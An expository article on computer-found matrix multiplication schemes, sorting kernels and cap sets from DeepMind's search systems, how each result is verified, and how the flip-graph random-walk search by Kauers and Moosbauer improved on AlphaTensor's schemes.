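# How mathematicians absorbed and improved on machine-found algorithms and constructions

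## What the machines found and how each result can be checked

Machine-found algorithms and constructions are new mathematical objects found by computer search. Examples are a method for multiplying two matrices, a few lines of machine code that sort three numbers, and a large set of points with no three on a line. Mathematicians have searched for such objects by computer for decades. Between 2022 and 2025, the AI laboratory DeepMind (Google DeepMind since 2023) presented four systems that improved on the best human results for several well-studied problems: AlphaTensor (October 2022), AlphaDev (June 2023), FunSearch (December 2023) and AlphaEvolve (May 2025).

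Mathematicians and programmers then shortened some of the outputs, adapted others to different kinds of numbers, and in a few cases found a general rule behind a single example. They first had to know that the outputs were correct, which a short calculation can confirm for most of these results. The calculation is easiest to follow for matrix multiplication, though that case also needs the most vocabulary.

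### Matrix multiplication, schemes and rank

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The schoolbook rule for multiplying two 2×2 matrices A and B combines each row of A with each column of B. The top-left entry of the result C is c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, and the other three entries follow the same pattern, which makes eight multiplications in all. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough. Heule, Kauers and Seidl (2019), in *New ways to multiply 3 x 3-matrices*, set out his method in two steps. The first step forms seven products:

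- M₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- M₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
- M₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- M₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- M₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
- M₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- M₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The second step only adds and subtracts:

- c₁₁ = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇
- c₁₂ = M₃ + M₅
- c₂₁ = M₂ + M₄
- c₂₂ = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆

Strassen's method saves only one multiplication out of eight and needs more additions, but the saving grows with matrix size because the entries of A and B may themselves be matrices. Strassen's products always keep the factor from A on the left and the factor from B on the right, so they remain valid for blocks, and multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Using Strassen's method on the blocks and again inside each block takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, where the schoolbook rule takes 64. Repeating this for N×N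 matrices reduces the number of operations from about N³ to about N^2.807.

A recipe of this kind is called a *scheme*. It consists of a list of products, each a sum of entries of the first matrix times a sum of entries of the second, and a way to combine them. A scheme of *format* (n, m, p) multiplies an n×m matrix by an m×p matrix, and its *rank* is the number of multiplications it uses. Strassen's scheme has format (2, 2, 2) and rank 7.

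Mathematicians usually describe the task with a fixed three-dimensional table of zeros and ones, the matrix multiplication tensor. For 2×2 matrices, the first dimension of the table lists the four entries of A, the second those of B and the third those of C. A cell contains 1 if the product of its A entry and its B entry is one of the terms added to form its C entry, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells contain a 1, one for each multiplication in the schoolbook method.

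A single multiplication in a scheme also fills such a table. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, write it as a *rank-one tensor* A⊗B⊗Γ, where A lists what to take from the first matrix, B what to take from the second, and Γ where the product goes. Strassen's M₇ becomes (a₁₂ − a₂₂) ⊗ (b₂₁ + b₂₂) ⊗ c₁₁. Multiplying out the brackets puts +1 in two cells of the table and −1 in two others, and leaves the other sixty at zero. A scheme is correct exactly when its rank-one tensors add up, cell by cell, to the matrix multiplication tensor. Finding a faster scheme therefore means writing that tensor as a sum of fewer rank-one tensors.

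Whether a scheme is correct can depend on the number system. In *characteristic 2*, also written mod 2, the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0, so addition and subtraction are the same operation. Terms that would add up to 2 in ordinary arithmetic cancel. A scheme that relies on these cancellations works mod 2 but fails for ordinary numbers. However, any scheme with whole-number coefficients that works in ordinary arithmetic also works mod 2.

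### Four search systems

AlphaTensor searches for schemes by playing a one-player game, which Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) describe in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. The game starts with the matrix multiplication tensor. Each move subtracts a rank-one tensor with coefficients from a small set, such as −2 to 2, and the game ends when every cell is zero. The player loses one point per move, so the best game is the shortest. A player who reaches the move limit first loses further points, based on an upper bound for the rank of what remains. For most formats of interest, each turn offers more than a trillion moves. A neural network narrows the choice and guides a tree search, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go and chess. The network learns from finished games and from artificial examples with known answers. The output is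 three tables of coefficients, one for each position in A⊗B⊗Γ.

The best-known of these outputs is an algorithm that multiplies 4×4 matrices mod 2 with 47 multiplications, where two rounds of Strassen's method need 49. For 5×5 matrices, also mod 2, AlphaTensor lowered the count from 98 to 96, which Kauers and Moosbauer soon reduced to 95. Retellings can easily omit the restriction to mod 2. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor did not get below 49 for 4×4 matrices, although it found more than 14,000 essentially different schemes with that count. It did improve on the known counts for other formats in ordinary arithmetic, such as multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix, which went from 80 multiplications to 76.

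*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, which plays a similar game to build *sorting kernels*, short fixed sequences of machine instructions that sort a small number of values. Larger sorting programs call these kernels repeatedly. Each move adds one instruction to the program, such as "compare these two values" or "copy this value if the last comparison came out smaller". One part of the score depends on how the program's results on a set of test inputs compare with the correctly sorted ones, and the other on the program's length or measured running time. The output is assembly code, the human-readable form of machine instructions. AlphaDev's kernel for three values has 17 instructions against 18 for the human benchmark, and its kernel for five values has 42 against 46. For four values it matched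 the benchmark at 28.

FunSearch moved the search from finished objects to programs that build them. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how it uses a large language model, a system trained on text and code to continue its input, to write new variants of a program. The user writes an *evaluator*, which scores each candidate, and a program skeleton that stays fixed except for one short function. The system shows the language model two earlier versions of this function, the better one last, and the model writes a third. The evaluator runs the new version, discards it if it fails or exceeds its time limit, and otherwise stores it with its score for use in later rounds. The published results took on the order of a million model-written versions.

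The main test was the cap set problem. A *cap set* is a set of points in n dimensions, with every coordinate equal to 0, 1 or 2 and arithmetic taken mod 3, in which no three points lie on a line. The question is how large such a set can be. FunSearch evolves a *priority function*, which assigns each point a priority. The skeleton then builds a cap set greedily, going through the points from highest priority to lowest and adding each one that does not complete a line. The search began with a function that gives every point the same priority. If ties are broken in dictionary order, this function yields all points whose coordinates are only 0 and 1, or 2⁸ = 256 points in eight dimensions. The best function FunSearch found yields 512 points, more than any previously known cap set in that dimension. Only four of 140 runs reached 512. The output is a short Python function, and running it inside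 the skeleton lists the points. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used the method on admissible sets, from which mathematicians build large cap sets in high dimensions, and on rules for packing items into bins.

AlphaEvolve extends the same idea to whole programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a population of programs in which a language model alters some of the better ones and an evaluator, normally written by the user, scores the new versions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the code may be in any programming language and that the user also supplies instructions and a first program. In mathematical uses, the evolved program typically produces an object, such as a set of points or the coefficient tables of a scheme, and the evaluator scores that object. The main result in matrix multiplication,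 reported by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), is a scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications over the complex numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with a square root of −1. The scheme therefore also works for matrices of ordinary numbers, although complex values appear in the intermediate steps. Other researchers later found a version that uses only fractions. AlphaTensor's scheme needs one fewer multiplication, 47, but is valid only mod 2.

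### Checking a scheme: the Brent equations

To check a scheme, one compares the sum of its rank-one tensors with the matrix multiplication tensor, cell by cell. Each cell gives one equation, and together these are the Brent equations, which Richard Brent set out in 1970.

For a scheme of rank r, let αₗ(i₁, i₂) be the coefficient of the entry in row i₁ and column i₂ of A in the product Mₗ. Let βₗ(j₁, j₂) be the same for B, and let γₗ(k₁, k₂) be the coefficient of Mₗ in the entry of C at row k₁ and column k₂. The scheme is correct if, for every choice of the six indices,

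α₁(i₁, i₂) · β₁(j₁, j₂) · γ₁(k₁, k₂) + … + αᵣ(i₁, i₂) · βᵣ(j₁, j₂) · γᵣ(k₁, k₂)

equals 1 when i₂ = j₁, i₁ = k₁ and j₂ = k₂, and equals 0 in every other case. The three conditions only restate the schoolbook rule: a₁₂b₂₁ belongs in c₁₁, and a₁₂b₁₁ belongs nowhere.

For example, in one equation of Strassen's scheme, the total coefficient of a₂₂b₂₂ in c₁₁ must be zero because that product should not appear there. Each row below gives the coefficients of a₂₂ and b₂₂ in one of Strassen's seven products and the coefficient of that product in c₁₁.

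| Product | a₂₂ | b₂₂ | In c₁₁ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M₃ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| M₄ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| M₅ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| M₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M₇ | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The contributions add up to 1 − 1 = 0, as the equation requires. Sixty-three similar sums complete the proof. It holds for every pair of 2×2 matrices because it compares the formulas themselves, not their results for particular numbers.

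The same table shows what the restriction to characteristic 2 means. Replacing every minus sign in Strassen's scheme with a plus changes the sum above to 1 + 1 = 2. In ordinary arithmetic the altered scheme fails, because c₁₁ now contains an unwanted 2a₂₂b₂₂. Mod 2 the sum is still 0, and the altered scheme satisfies this equation and all the others. As *Local Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2019) explains, multiplication mod 2 is the logical "and" while addition is "exclusive or". An equation can therefore be checked by counting the products in which all three coefficients are 1. The count must be odd where the schoolbook rule requires a 1, and even elsewhere.

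For n×n matrices, A, B and C each have n² entries to choose from, so there are n² · n² · n² = n⁶ equations. For a general format there are (nmp)². *On the local dimensions of solutions of Brent equations* (2023) gives this formula and the number of coefficients a scheme must specify. The table below shows the arithmetic for the square formats; the last column is the number of equations times the rank.

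| Matrices | Rank of scheme | Coefficients | Equations | Terms to add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 7 | 84 | 64 | 448 |
| 3×3 | 23 | 621 | 729 | 16,767 |
| 4×4, mod 2 | 47 | 2,256 | 4,096 | 192,512 |
| 4×4, complex | 48 | 2,304 | 4,096 | 196,608 |
| 5×5, mod 2 | 96 | 7,200 | 15,625 | 1,500,000 |

A person could check the first row by hand in about an hour, and a laptop can check the last almost instantly. Finding a scheme is much harder because the coefficients are unknown and every equation is cubic in them. Heule and colleagues used about 35 years of computing time to collect their schemes for 3×3 matrices, but checking any one of them requires computing fewer than 17,000 terms.

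Copying and arithmetic can still introduce errors. Rounded arithmetic cannot establish that a sum is exactly zero, so authors calculate with whole numbers or exact fractions. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026), for example, reports a check of one of its schemes in exact rational arithmetic. For complex coefficients, the real part of each sum must equal the required 0 or 1, and the imaginary part must be zero. Mistakes are also common with the third table, because many publications print it with rows and columns exchanged to make some formulas look more symmetric. *An Exact 56-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for General 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026) comes with a verifier that rebuilds the three tables from the printed instructions and tests all 729 equations in whole numbers, then again mod 2 and mod 3. The repeats are logically redundant, but they help to catch programming mistakes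 such as a wrong sign or an exchanged pair of indices.

AlphaTensor's game already includes this check in another form. If subtracting the rank-one tensors reduces the starting table to zero, the tensors must add up to that table. Readers don't have to trust the game, though, because they can rerun the check from scratch using only the three published tables.

### Checking a sorting kernel

A sorting kernel must work for every possible set of numbers, and there are far too many to try. If the kernel only compares and moves values, testing one input for each possible ordering is enough. Such a kernel behaves identically on (2, 9, 5) and (10, 300, 20), because every comparison comes out the same way.

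Three different values can arrive in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. Ties add seven more cases. In six of these, exactly two values are equal, because there are three possible pairs and each pair can be smaller or larger than the remaining value. In the seventh, all three values are equal. A complete test therefore needs 13 inputs.

Ties need to be tested separately, because a kernel that passes the six strict orders could still fail when values are equal. For example, a faulty routine for finding the smaller of x and y might copy x into the output if x is less than y, and y if x is greater than y. This works whenever the values differ, but when they are equal the routine copies neither, and the output keeps whatever was there before.

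The test proves that the kernel sorts, and counting its lines gives its length. To check speed, Mankowitz and colleagues had to measure running times on 100 machines and take a low percentile to reduce the effect of interference from other work. Some routines can't be tested completely. When they used AlphaDev to improve a routine that decodes numbers in a Google data format, they scored correctness on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. Passing them is good evidence that the routine works, but not a proof like the one 13 inputs provide for sorting three values.

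### Checking a cap set

The check for cap sets uses the fact that, in arithmetic mod 3, any two different points determine exactly one third point on their line. In each coordinate, the third point has the same value as the other two if they agree, and the remaining one of 0, 1 and 2 if they differ. The third point for (0, 1) and (0, 2) is (0, 0), and for (0, 1) and (1, 0) it is (2, 2).

In two dimensions, the four points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a cap set. They make six pairs, and the third points on the lines through them are (0, 2), (2, 0), (2, 2), (2, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Each of these contains a 2, so none belongs to the set. The same procedure can check FunSearch's set in eight dimensions, whose 512 points make 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs. A program computes the third point for each pair, and if none of these points is in the set, it is a cap set.

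This test requires only the list of points, not the priority function. Running the function inside FunSearch's skeleton gives a second assurance that the set is valid, because the skeleton rejects any point that would complete a line. Even a poor priority function therefore produces a valid set, though it may be small, and the evaluator only has to count the points.

### Claims that need other evidence

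A successful check proves that an object has a certain property, but claims about records often go further. The 512 points prove that a cap set of that size exists in eight dimensions, but a larger one may exist; mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, therefore overstate the result when they credit FunSearch with solving the cap set problem. Similarly, multiplying 2×2 matrices is known to require at least seven multiplications, but for 3×3 matrices the best known scheme uses 23, and mathematicians have ruled out only schemes with 18 or fewer. Mankowitz and colleagues did show that no kernel for three values is shorter than 17 instructions in their setting. Even with shortcuts, searching through roughly 10³² programs took more than three days, and they considered the approach infeasible for four or more values.

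Novelty also needs separate evidence. A change of basis can turn one correct scheme into another of the same rank that looks entirely different, and Heule and colleagues do not count such a scheme as new. They compare quantities that no change of basis affects, such as how many of the coefficient matrices have matrix rank 1, 2 or 3. Different counts prove that no change of basis turns one scheme into the other.

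Some outputs cannot be checked completely because the goal is statistical. A rule for packing items into bins is scored on sample loads, and a good score on those does not prove that the rule will do well on others. Writing an evaluator can also take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. An evaluator that leaves out one of those constraints will give a high score to something its author did not want. The Brent equations and the test for lines do not have this problem, because they are the definitions of a correct scheme and of a cap set.

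### Correctness without a reason

The exact checks use only the finished object, so they work the same way whether a neural network, a language model or a person produced it. For the same reason, they don't provide an *explanation*, meaning an account of why the result works that people can state without the code or table and apply to new cases. A mathematician who has verified the 4,096 sums knows that 47 multiplications suffice mod 2, but not why 47 is possible or whether the same trick would help with larger matrices.

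Human discoveries can leave the same gap. In 1976 Julian Laderman published the first scheme for multiplying 3×3 matrices with 23 multiplications. According to Heule and colleagues, he claimed to have solved the Brent equations by hand and promised to explain how in a later paper. That paper seems never to have appeared. Anyone could confirm the scheme by checking its 729 equations, but Alexandre Sedoglavic gave the first convincing derivation of it from Strassen's 2×2 scheme only in 2017.

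## Improving a scheme by small exact changes: the flip graph

Manuel Kauers and his doctoral student Jakob Moosbauer, of Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, used AlphaTensor's published schemes as starting points for their own searches. On 8 October 2022, three days after the AlphaTensor paper appeared, they posted a reply with a scheme that multiplies 5×5 matrices mod 2 with 95 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaTensor's 96. They also announced a new scheme for 4×4 matrices mod 2 with 47 multiplications. AlphaTensor's scheme uses the same number, but no change of basis or other symmetry turns one scheme into the other.

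Kauers and Moosbauer explained their method in December 2022. It starts from a correct scheme and changes a few terms at a time, keeping the scheme correct after every change. Each change is either a *flip*, which leaves the rank as it is, or a *reduction*, which lowers it.

### Flips

Suppose a scheme contains two terms with the same first factor, A⊗B⊗Γ and A⊗B'⊗Γ'. A flip replaces them as follows:

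A⊗B⊗Γ + A⊗B'⊗Γ' = A⊗(B+B')⊗Γ + A⊗B'⊗(Γ'−Γ)

Expanding the right-hand side confirms the identity. Its first term equals A⊗B⊗Γ + A⊗B'⊗Γ, and its second equals A⊗B'⊗Γ' − A⊗B'⊗Γ. The two A⊗B'⊗Γ terms cancel, leaving the left-hand side.

The schoolbook method for 2×2 matrices, for example, contains the terms a₁₁⊗b₁₁⊗c₁₁ and a₁₁⊗b₁₂⊗c₁₂, which share the factor a₁₁. A flip turns them into a₁₁⊗(b₁₁+b₁₂)⊗c₁₁ and a₁₁⊗b₁₂⊗(c₁₂−c₁₁). The new method adds a₁₁(b₁₁+b₁₂) to c₁₁, which includes an unwanted a₁₁b₁₂. It then subtracts a₁₁b₁₂, a product it already computes for c₁₂. The method is still correct and still takes eight multiplications, but it now needs one more addition and one more subtraction, so the flip alone makes it slightly worse.

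The shared factor can be in any of the three positions, and one can usually choose which of the remaining factors to combine. Every flip is reversible. Mod 2, repeating a flip undoes it, because adding the same thing twice changes nothing.

Because the identity is exact, a flip does not change the sum of the scheme's terms. A scheme that satisfies the Brent equations before a flip therefore satisfies them afterwards, so a search that moves by flips from a correct scheme never produces an incorrect one.

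A change of basis also keeps a scheme correct, but it cannot help lower the rank. For any invertible matrix U, the product AB equals (AU)(U⁻¹B), so one can replace A by AU and B by U⁻¹B throughout the scheme. This changes all the terms together and preserves the relations between them, so if no terms could merge before, none can merge afterward. A flip changes only two terms, so a changed term may come to match an unchanged one.

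### Reductions

Kauers and Moosbauer illustrate the reduction with three terms that become two:

a₁₁⊗b₁₁⊗c₁₁ + a₁₁⊗b₁₂⊗c₃₁ + a₁₁⊗(b₁₁+b₁₂)⊗c₂₂
= a₁₁⊗b₁₁⊗(c₁₁+c₂₂) + a₁₁⊗b₁₂⊗(c₃₁+c₂₂)

The left-hand side uses the three products a₁₁b₁₁, a₁₁b₁₂ and a₁₁(b₁₁+b₁₂). The third is the sum of the first two, so it does not need its own multiplication. Wherever the scheme used a₁₁(b₁₁+b₁₂), here in c₂₂, it can add a₁₁b₁₁ and a₁₁b₁₂ instead.

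The same thing works whenever several terms agree in one factor, up to a numerical multiple, and their factors in a second position are linearly dependent, meaning one is a linear combination of the others. Substituting that combination and multiplying out splits one term into pieces that can be merged into the remaining terms. Kauers and Moosbauer call a scheme containing such a group *reducible*. In the simplest case, two terms agree in two positions and merge directly: A⊗B⊗Γ + A⊗B⊗Γ' = A⊗B⊗(Γ+Γ').

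Flips are useful because they can make an irreducible scheme reducible. For example, no reduction applies to the terms A⊗B⊗Γ, A⊗B'⊗Γ' and A'⊗(B+B')⊗Γ, where the letters stand for unrelated factors, because no two terms agree in more than one position. Flipping the two terms that contain A gives A⊗(B+B')⊗Γ and A⊗B'⊗(Γ'−Γ). The first of these agrees with A'⊗(B+B')⊗Γ in two positions, so the two merge into (A+A')⊗(B+B')⊗Γ, and the scheme needs one fewer multiplication.

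### Why the moves are these, and why the search runs mod 2

Kauers and Moosbauer proved that flips are nearly the only way to exchange two terms for two others. If two terms agree in at most one factor and a different pair has the same sum, then the original terms must share a factor, and both new terms must contain that factor, in each case up to a multiple. The other factors of the new terms must be combinations of the corresponding old ones. So if two terms have no factor in common, no other pair can replace them.

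Mod 2, the theorem allows only flips, because the only nonzero combinations of B and B' are B, B' and B+B'. If two irreducible schemes mod 2 have the same rank and differ in exactly two terms, a single flip leads from one to the other. Any move that cannot be reproduced by flips must therefore change at least three terms at once. One of the open questions at the end of the paper is when such a move would lead to schemes that no sequence of flips can reach.

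The theorem also explains the choice of number system. A flip needs a shared factor, and shared factors are more common when there are fewer possible factors. For 2×2 matrices mod 2, the possible factors are the 2⁴ − 1 = 15 nonzero tables. If the coefficients may be −1, 0 or 1, there are 40, counting a table and its negative as one. For 5×5 matrices, the counts are about 34 million and 424 billion. If the coefficients may be any fraction, there are infinitely many possible factors.

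Arithmetic mod 2 is also convenient for the computer, which can store a factor as a string of bits. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) gives simplicity and efficiency as the main reasons later programs still work this way. Kauers and Moosbauer could carry some, but not all, of their schemes over to ordinary numbers by a procedure called lifting.

### The flip graph for 2×2 matrices

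The *flip graph* is a network whose points are the correct schemes for one format and whose links are flips and reductions. A flip joins two points of the same rank, and a reduction leads from a point to one of lower rank. Kauers and Moosbauer treat two schemes as the same point if a symmetry, such as a change of basis, turns one into the other.

For 2×2 matrices mod 2 and ranks up to eight, the part of the graph that contains the schoolbook method is small enough to compute in full. It has 272 points and 1,183 links, seven of which are reductions. Strassen's scheme is eight steps from the schoolbook method. The schoolbook method allows many flips, but they all produce equivalent schemes, so it has one neighbour.

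Kauers and Moosbauer conclude that the flip graph offers a new explanation for the existence of Strassen's algorithm. It at least provides a derivation of Strassen's seven products, which can look as if they came from nowhere. A reader can start from the schoolbook rule and reach them in eight steps, each of which takes a line to verify. The derivation does not show why these steps lead to a scheme with seven multiplications, or where to look for a similar route when the matrices are larger. The computer found this route by mapping the nearby part of the graph, and it has to search again for larger formats.

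The map may also be incomplete. Kauers and Moosbauer looked for further schemes with a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Almost everything it found was in the part of the graph they already had. The exception was a scheme of rank eight with no neighbours, so no walk that stays at rank eight or below can reach it from the schoolbook method. They do not know whether other schemes are cut off in the same way.

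The search can reach such a scheme if it may also increase the rank. A split, the reverse of a reduction, replaces one term with two, for example A⊗B⊗Γ with A⊗B⊗(Γ−Γ') and A⊗B⊗Γ'. Kauers and Moosbauer proved that, with splits allowed, a path connects every correct scheme to the schoolbook method. They split the terms of a given scheme until the third factor of every term is a single entry, merge terms where possible, and then do the same with the second factors, which leaves the schoolbook method.

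This theorem does not guarantee that their search will succeed, because the search never splits a term. Many splits are possible at every point, and in 2022 they had no good rule for when to split or which split to choose. Later programs do include steps that increase the number of terms.

### The random walk

The basic search is a random walk through the graph. Given a scheme and a limit on the number of steps, the program proceeds as follows:

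1. If the scheme has no neighbours, stop without a result.
2. If the current scheme is reducible, reduce it and return the new scheme.
3. If one of its neighbours is reducible, reduce that neighbour and return the new scheme.
4. Otherwise, move to a randomly chosen neighbour and go back to step 2, until the limit is reached.

The program does not learn from earlier walks or score the schemes it passes through. It needs almost no memory because it only has to store the current scheme. Written in C, it can follow a path of 100 million steps within minutes.

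Later programs are even simpler because they don't look for reductions and keep flipping until a term becomes zero. According to *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs*, this is faster because looking for reductions takes more time than it saves. A flip produces a zero term when two terms agree in two factors. If B and B' are equal, then B+B' is zero mod 2, so the flip deletes one term and merges its contents into the other. According to *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (2025), such a program misses few reductions because most neighbours of a reducible scheme allow the same reduction, so a random flip rarely destroys it.

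Multiplying 3×3 matrices shows why the walks have to be long. The schoolbook method has rank 27 and again only one neighbour. Kauers and Moosbauer found 600 schemes at distance two, about 20,000 at distance three and nearly 600,000 at distance four. None of them is reducible, so an exhaustive search from the schoolbook method would have had to reach at least distance five to find an improvement, and computing all the schemes at that distance was no longer feasible.

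Random walks get much further because they do not try to search the whole neighbourhood. With a limit of ten million steps, almost all walks from the schoolbook method reached rank 24, and more than 95% reached rank 23, which matches Laderman's record.

No walk reached rank 22. This is only weak evidence that 22 is impossible, since the walks do not visit every scheme of rank 23. The ones that Kauers and Moosbauer reached belong to 584 separate parts of the graph, with 64,061 schemes in all. These outnumber the roughly 17,000 schemes that Heule, Kauers and Seidl had collected with SAT solvers, but do not include all of them. There may be no downward path from the schoolbook method to the missing schemes, or the walks may not have found one, and the graph is too large to tell which.

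Laderman's scheme, the best human result for this format, has no neighbours of rank 23, so a walk that started from it would stop at step 1. How far a walk can get therefore depends on more than the rank of its starting scheme.

### Searching one rank at a time

For larger matrices, a single walk from the schoolbook method rarely reaches a good scheme. A reduction can lead into a part of the graph from which no further reduction is reachable, and the basic walk stays there because it never increases the number of multiplications. *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (2025), which applies flips to matrices with special patterns of entries, describes the same problem and addresses it by keeping a varied pool of schemes and allowing some steps that increase the number of multiplications.

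Kauers and Moosbauer used a pool without the steps upwards. Their second algorithm repeats the basic walk many times at each rank:

1. Begin with a pool of schemes that all have the same rank. At the start, the pool contains only the schoolbook method.
2. Pick a scheme from the pool at random and walk from it for at most one million steps.
3. If the walk finds a scheme with one multiplication fewer, save it for the next pool.
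4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the next pool contains 20,000 schemes, then replace the old pool with it and continue from there, until the target rank is reached.

Each walk now only has to lower the rank by one. If walks from some of the 20,000 schemes find no reduction, the program draws other schemes, and the next pool fills with descendants of those that allowed one. Getting from the schoolbook method's 125 multiplications for 5×5 matrices down to 97 takes 28 such rounds, or roughly half a million successful walks.

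A pool can be less varied than its size suggests, because many of its schemes may belong to the same connected part of the graph. Kauers and Moosbauer had no efficient way to test for this. If they had, they could have limited the number of schemes from each part and covered more of the graph with the same amount of work.

### What the search found

Starting from the schoolbook method, the search matched or beat the best known rank for every format with dimensions from 2 to 5, except 5×5 matrices mod 2. The table below compares results for the formats where AlphaTensor or the flip graph had improved the record.

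| Format | Arithmetic | Schoolbook | Best known before | Flip graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 5) | any | 60 | 47, AlphaTensor | 47 |
| (4, 4, 4) | mod 2 | 64 | 47, AlphaTensor | 47 |
| (4, 4, 5) | mod 2 | 80 | 63, AlphaTensor | 60 |
| (4, 4, 5) | any | 80 | 63, AlphaTensor | 62 |
| (4, 5, 5) | any | 100 | 76, AlphaTensor | 76 |
| (5, 5, 5) | mod 2 | 125 | 96, AlphaTensor | 95 |
| (5, 5, 5) | any | 125 | 98, Sedoglavic and Smirnov | 97 |

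The largest improvement is for multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×5 matrix. AlphaTensor had lowered the record for this format from 64 multiplications to 63. The flip graph search went from 80 down to 60 without using AlphaTensor's scheme. The schemes with 60 multiplications are valid only mod 2, but some with 62, one fewer than AlphaTensor's, also work for ordinary numbers.

For 5×5 matrices, the search that started from the schoolbook method stopped at 97 multiplications. That beat the previous record of 98 in ordinary arithmetic, but mod 2 AlphaTensor had already reached 96. When Kauers and Moosbauer started a walk from AlphaTensor's scheme instead, they found schemes with 95 multiplications within seconds and eventually collected more than 30,000 of them.

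A 5×5 scheme with 95 multiplications is still slower than Strassen's method for very large matrices. Used repeatedly on blocks, it needs about N^2.83 operations, against Strassen's N^2.81. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*, a 5×5 scheme would need 91 multiplications to beat Strassen's method. The 4×4 schemes with 47 multiplications do beat it, with an exponent of about 2.78, but they work only mod 2.

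### What AlphaTensor contributed to the new records

Press accounts often describe these results in one of two ways. The Decoder's *Deepmind AlphaTensor record for matrix multiplication held for a good week* (2022) reports that the Austrian researchers built on DeepMind's work. Mackenzie (2023), in *After Artificial Intelligence Breaks Longstanding Matrix Multiplication Records, Humans Quickly Do Better*, credits a search method that people devised and ran on a small computer, without machine learning. Both are accurate for some of the results in the table.

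The 95-multiplication scheme depended on AlphaTensor's output. Kauers and Moosbauer's own search had not got below 97, and AlphaTensor's scheme gave them a starting point in a part of the graph that their walks had not reached. A few seconds of random flips could then find an improvement that AlphaTensor had missed. This is less surprising because AlphaTensor starts every game from the beginning and does not go back to alter two terms of a finished scheme, which is all the flip graph search does.

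For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor helped Kauers and Moosbauer only by showing that a better scheme existed. According to Quanta Magazine, they were already looking for new schemes with their own method when the AlphaTensor paper appeared, but they had skipped the 4×4 case because they did not believe that anyone could beat two rounds of Strassen's method. After reading that 47 multiplications were enough, they ran the search from scratch and found their own scheme with 47. Kauers told the magazine that they could have found it earlier if somebody had told them it was possible. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, compared this to the four-minute mile, which many runners managed once one had shown that it could be done. Quanta reports that the search took a week of computing time, which is probably the total for several processors, since the reply came only three days after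 AlphaTensor's paper.

The searches that produced the records for the format (4, 4, 5) and the 97-multiplication scheme for 5×5 matrices in ordinary arithmetic started from the schoolbook method, the least efficient scheme anyone would consider, and used no scheme from AlphaTensor. Mackenzie, however, writes that the flip-graph method requires a good starting point. He also dates the 62-multiplication scheme for (4, 4, 5) to within a week of AlphaTensor's publication, although Kauers and Moosbauer reported it in the December paper.

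### In what sense people improved on the machine

In Computational Complexity's *Alpha Tensor* (2022), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow was pleased that the best result for 5×5 matrices did not, for the moment, belong to a machine. He described the reduction to 95 multiplications as the kind of small improvement that often follows a breakthrough. A commenter objected that if going from 96 to 95 is a small improvement, going from 98 to 96 can hardly be a breakthrough, especially as each further step is harder. Both results, the commenter added, came from clever computer searches and were "of the same nature". Fortnow asked in reply whether Kauers and Moosbauer would have tried at all if AlphaTensor had not shown that such improvements were possible. According to Quanta Magazine, they would have continued their search anyway, but not for 4×4 matrices.

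The commenter is right that a computer found the 95-term scheme. No person spotted an unnecessary term among AlphaTensor's 96. People designed the moves, proved that no other exchange of two terms exists mod 2, chose the number system that makes flips frequent, and divided the search into steps of one rank. But people also designed AlphaTensor's game, scoring and training, so human design alone does not distinguish the flip-graph search from AlphaTensor.

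A person can understand more of the flip graph search than of AlphaTensor's search. Nobody can tell from the weights of AlphaTensor's neural network why it ranks one move above another. The flip graph search picks each flip at random, so a reader who understands the identity for the flip and the rule for reductions knows everything the program does and could carry out each step on paper.

Knowing how the search works does not explain its result, however. Recording the walk to 95 would not help much, because the record would be a long list of flips that are easy to verify but were made for no reason.

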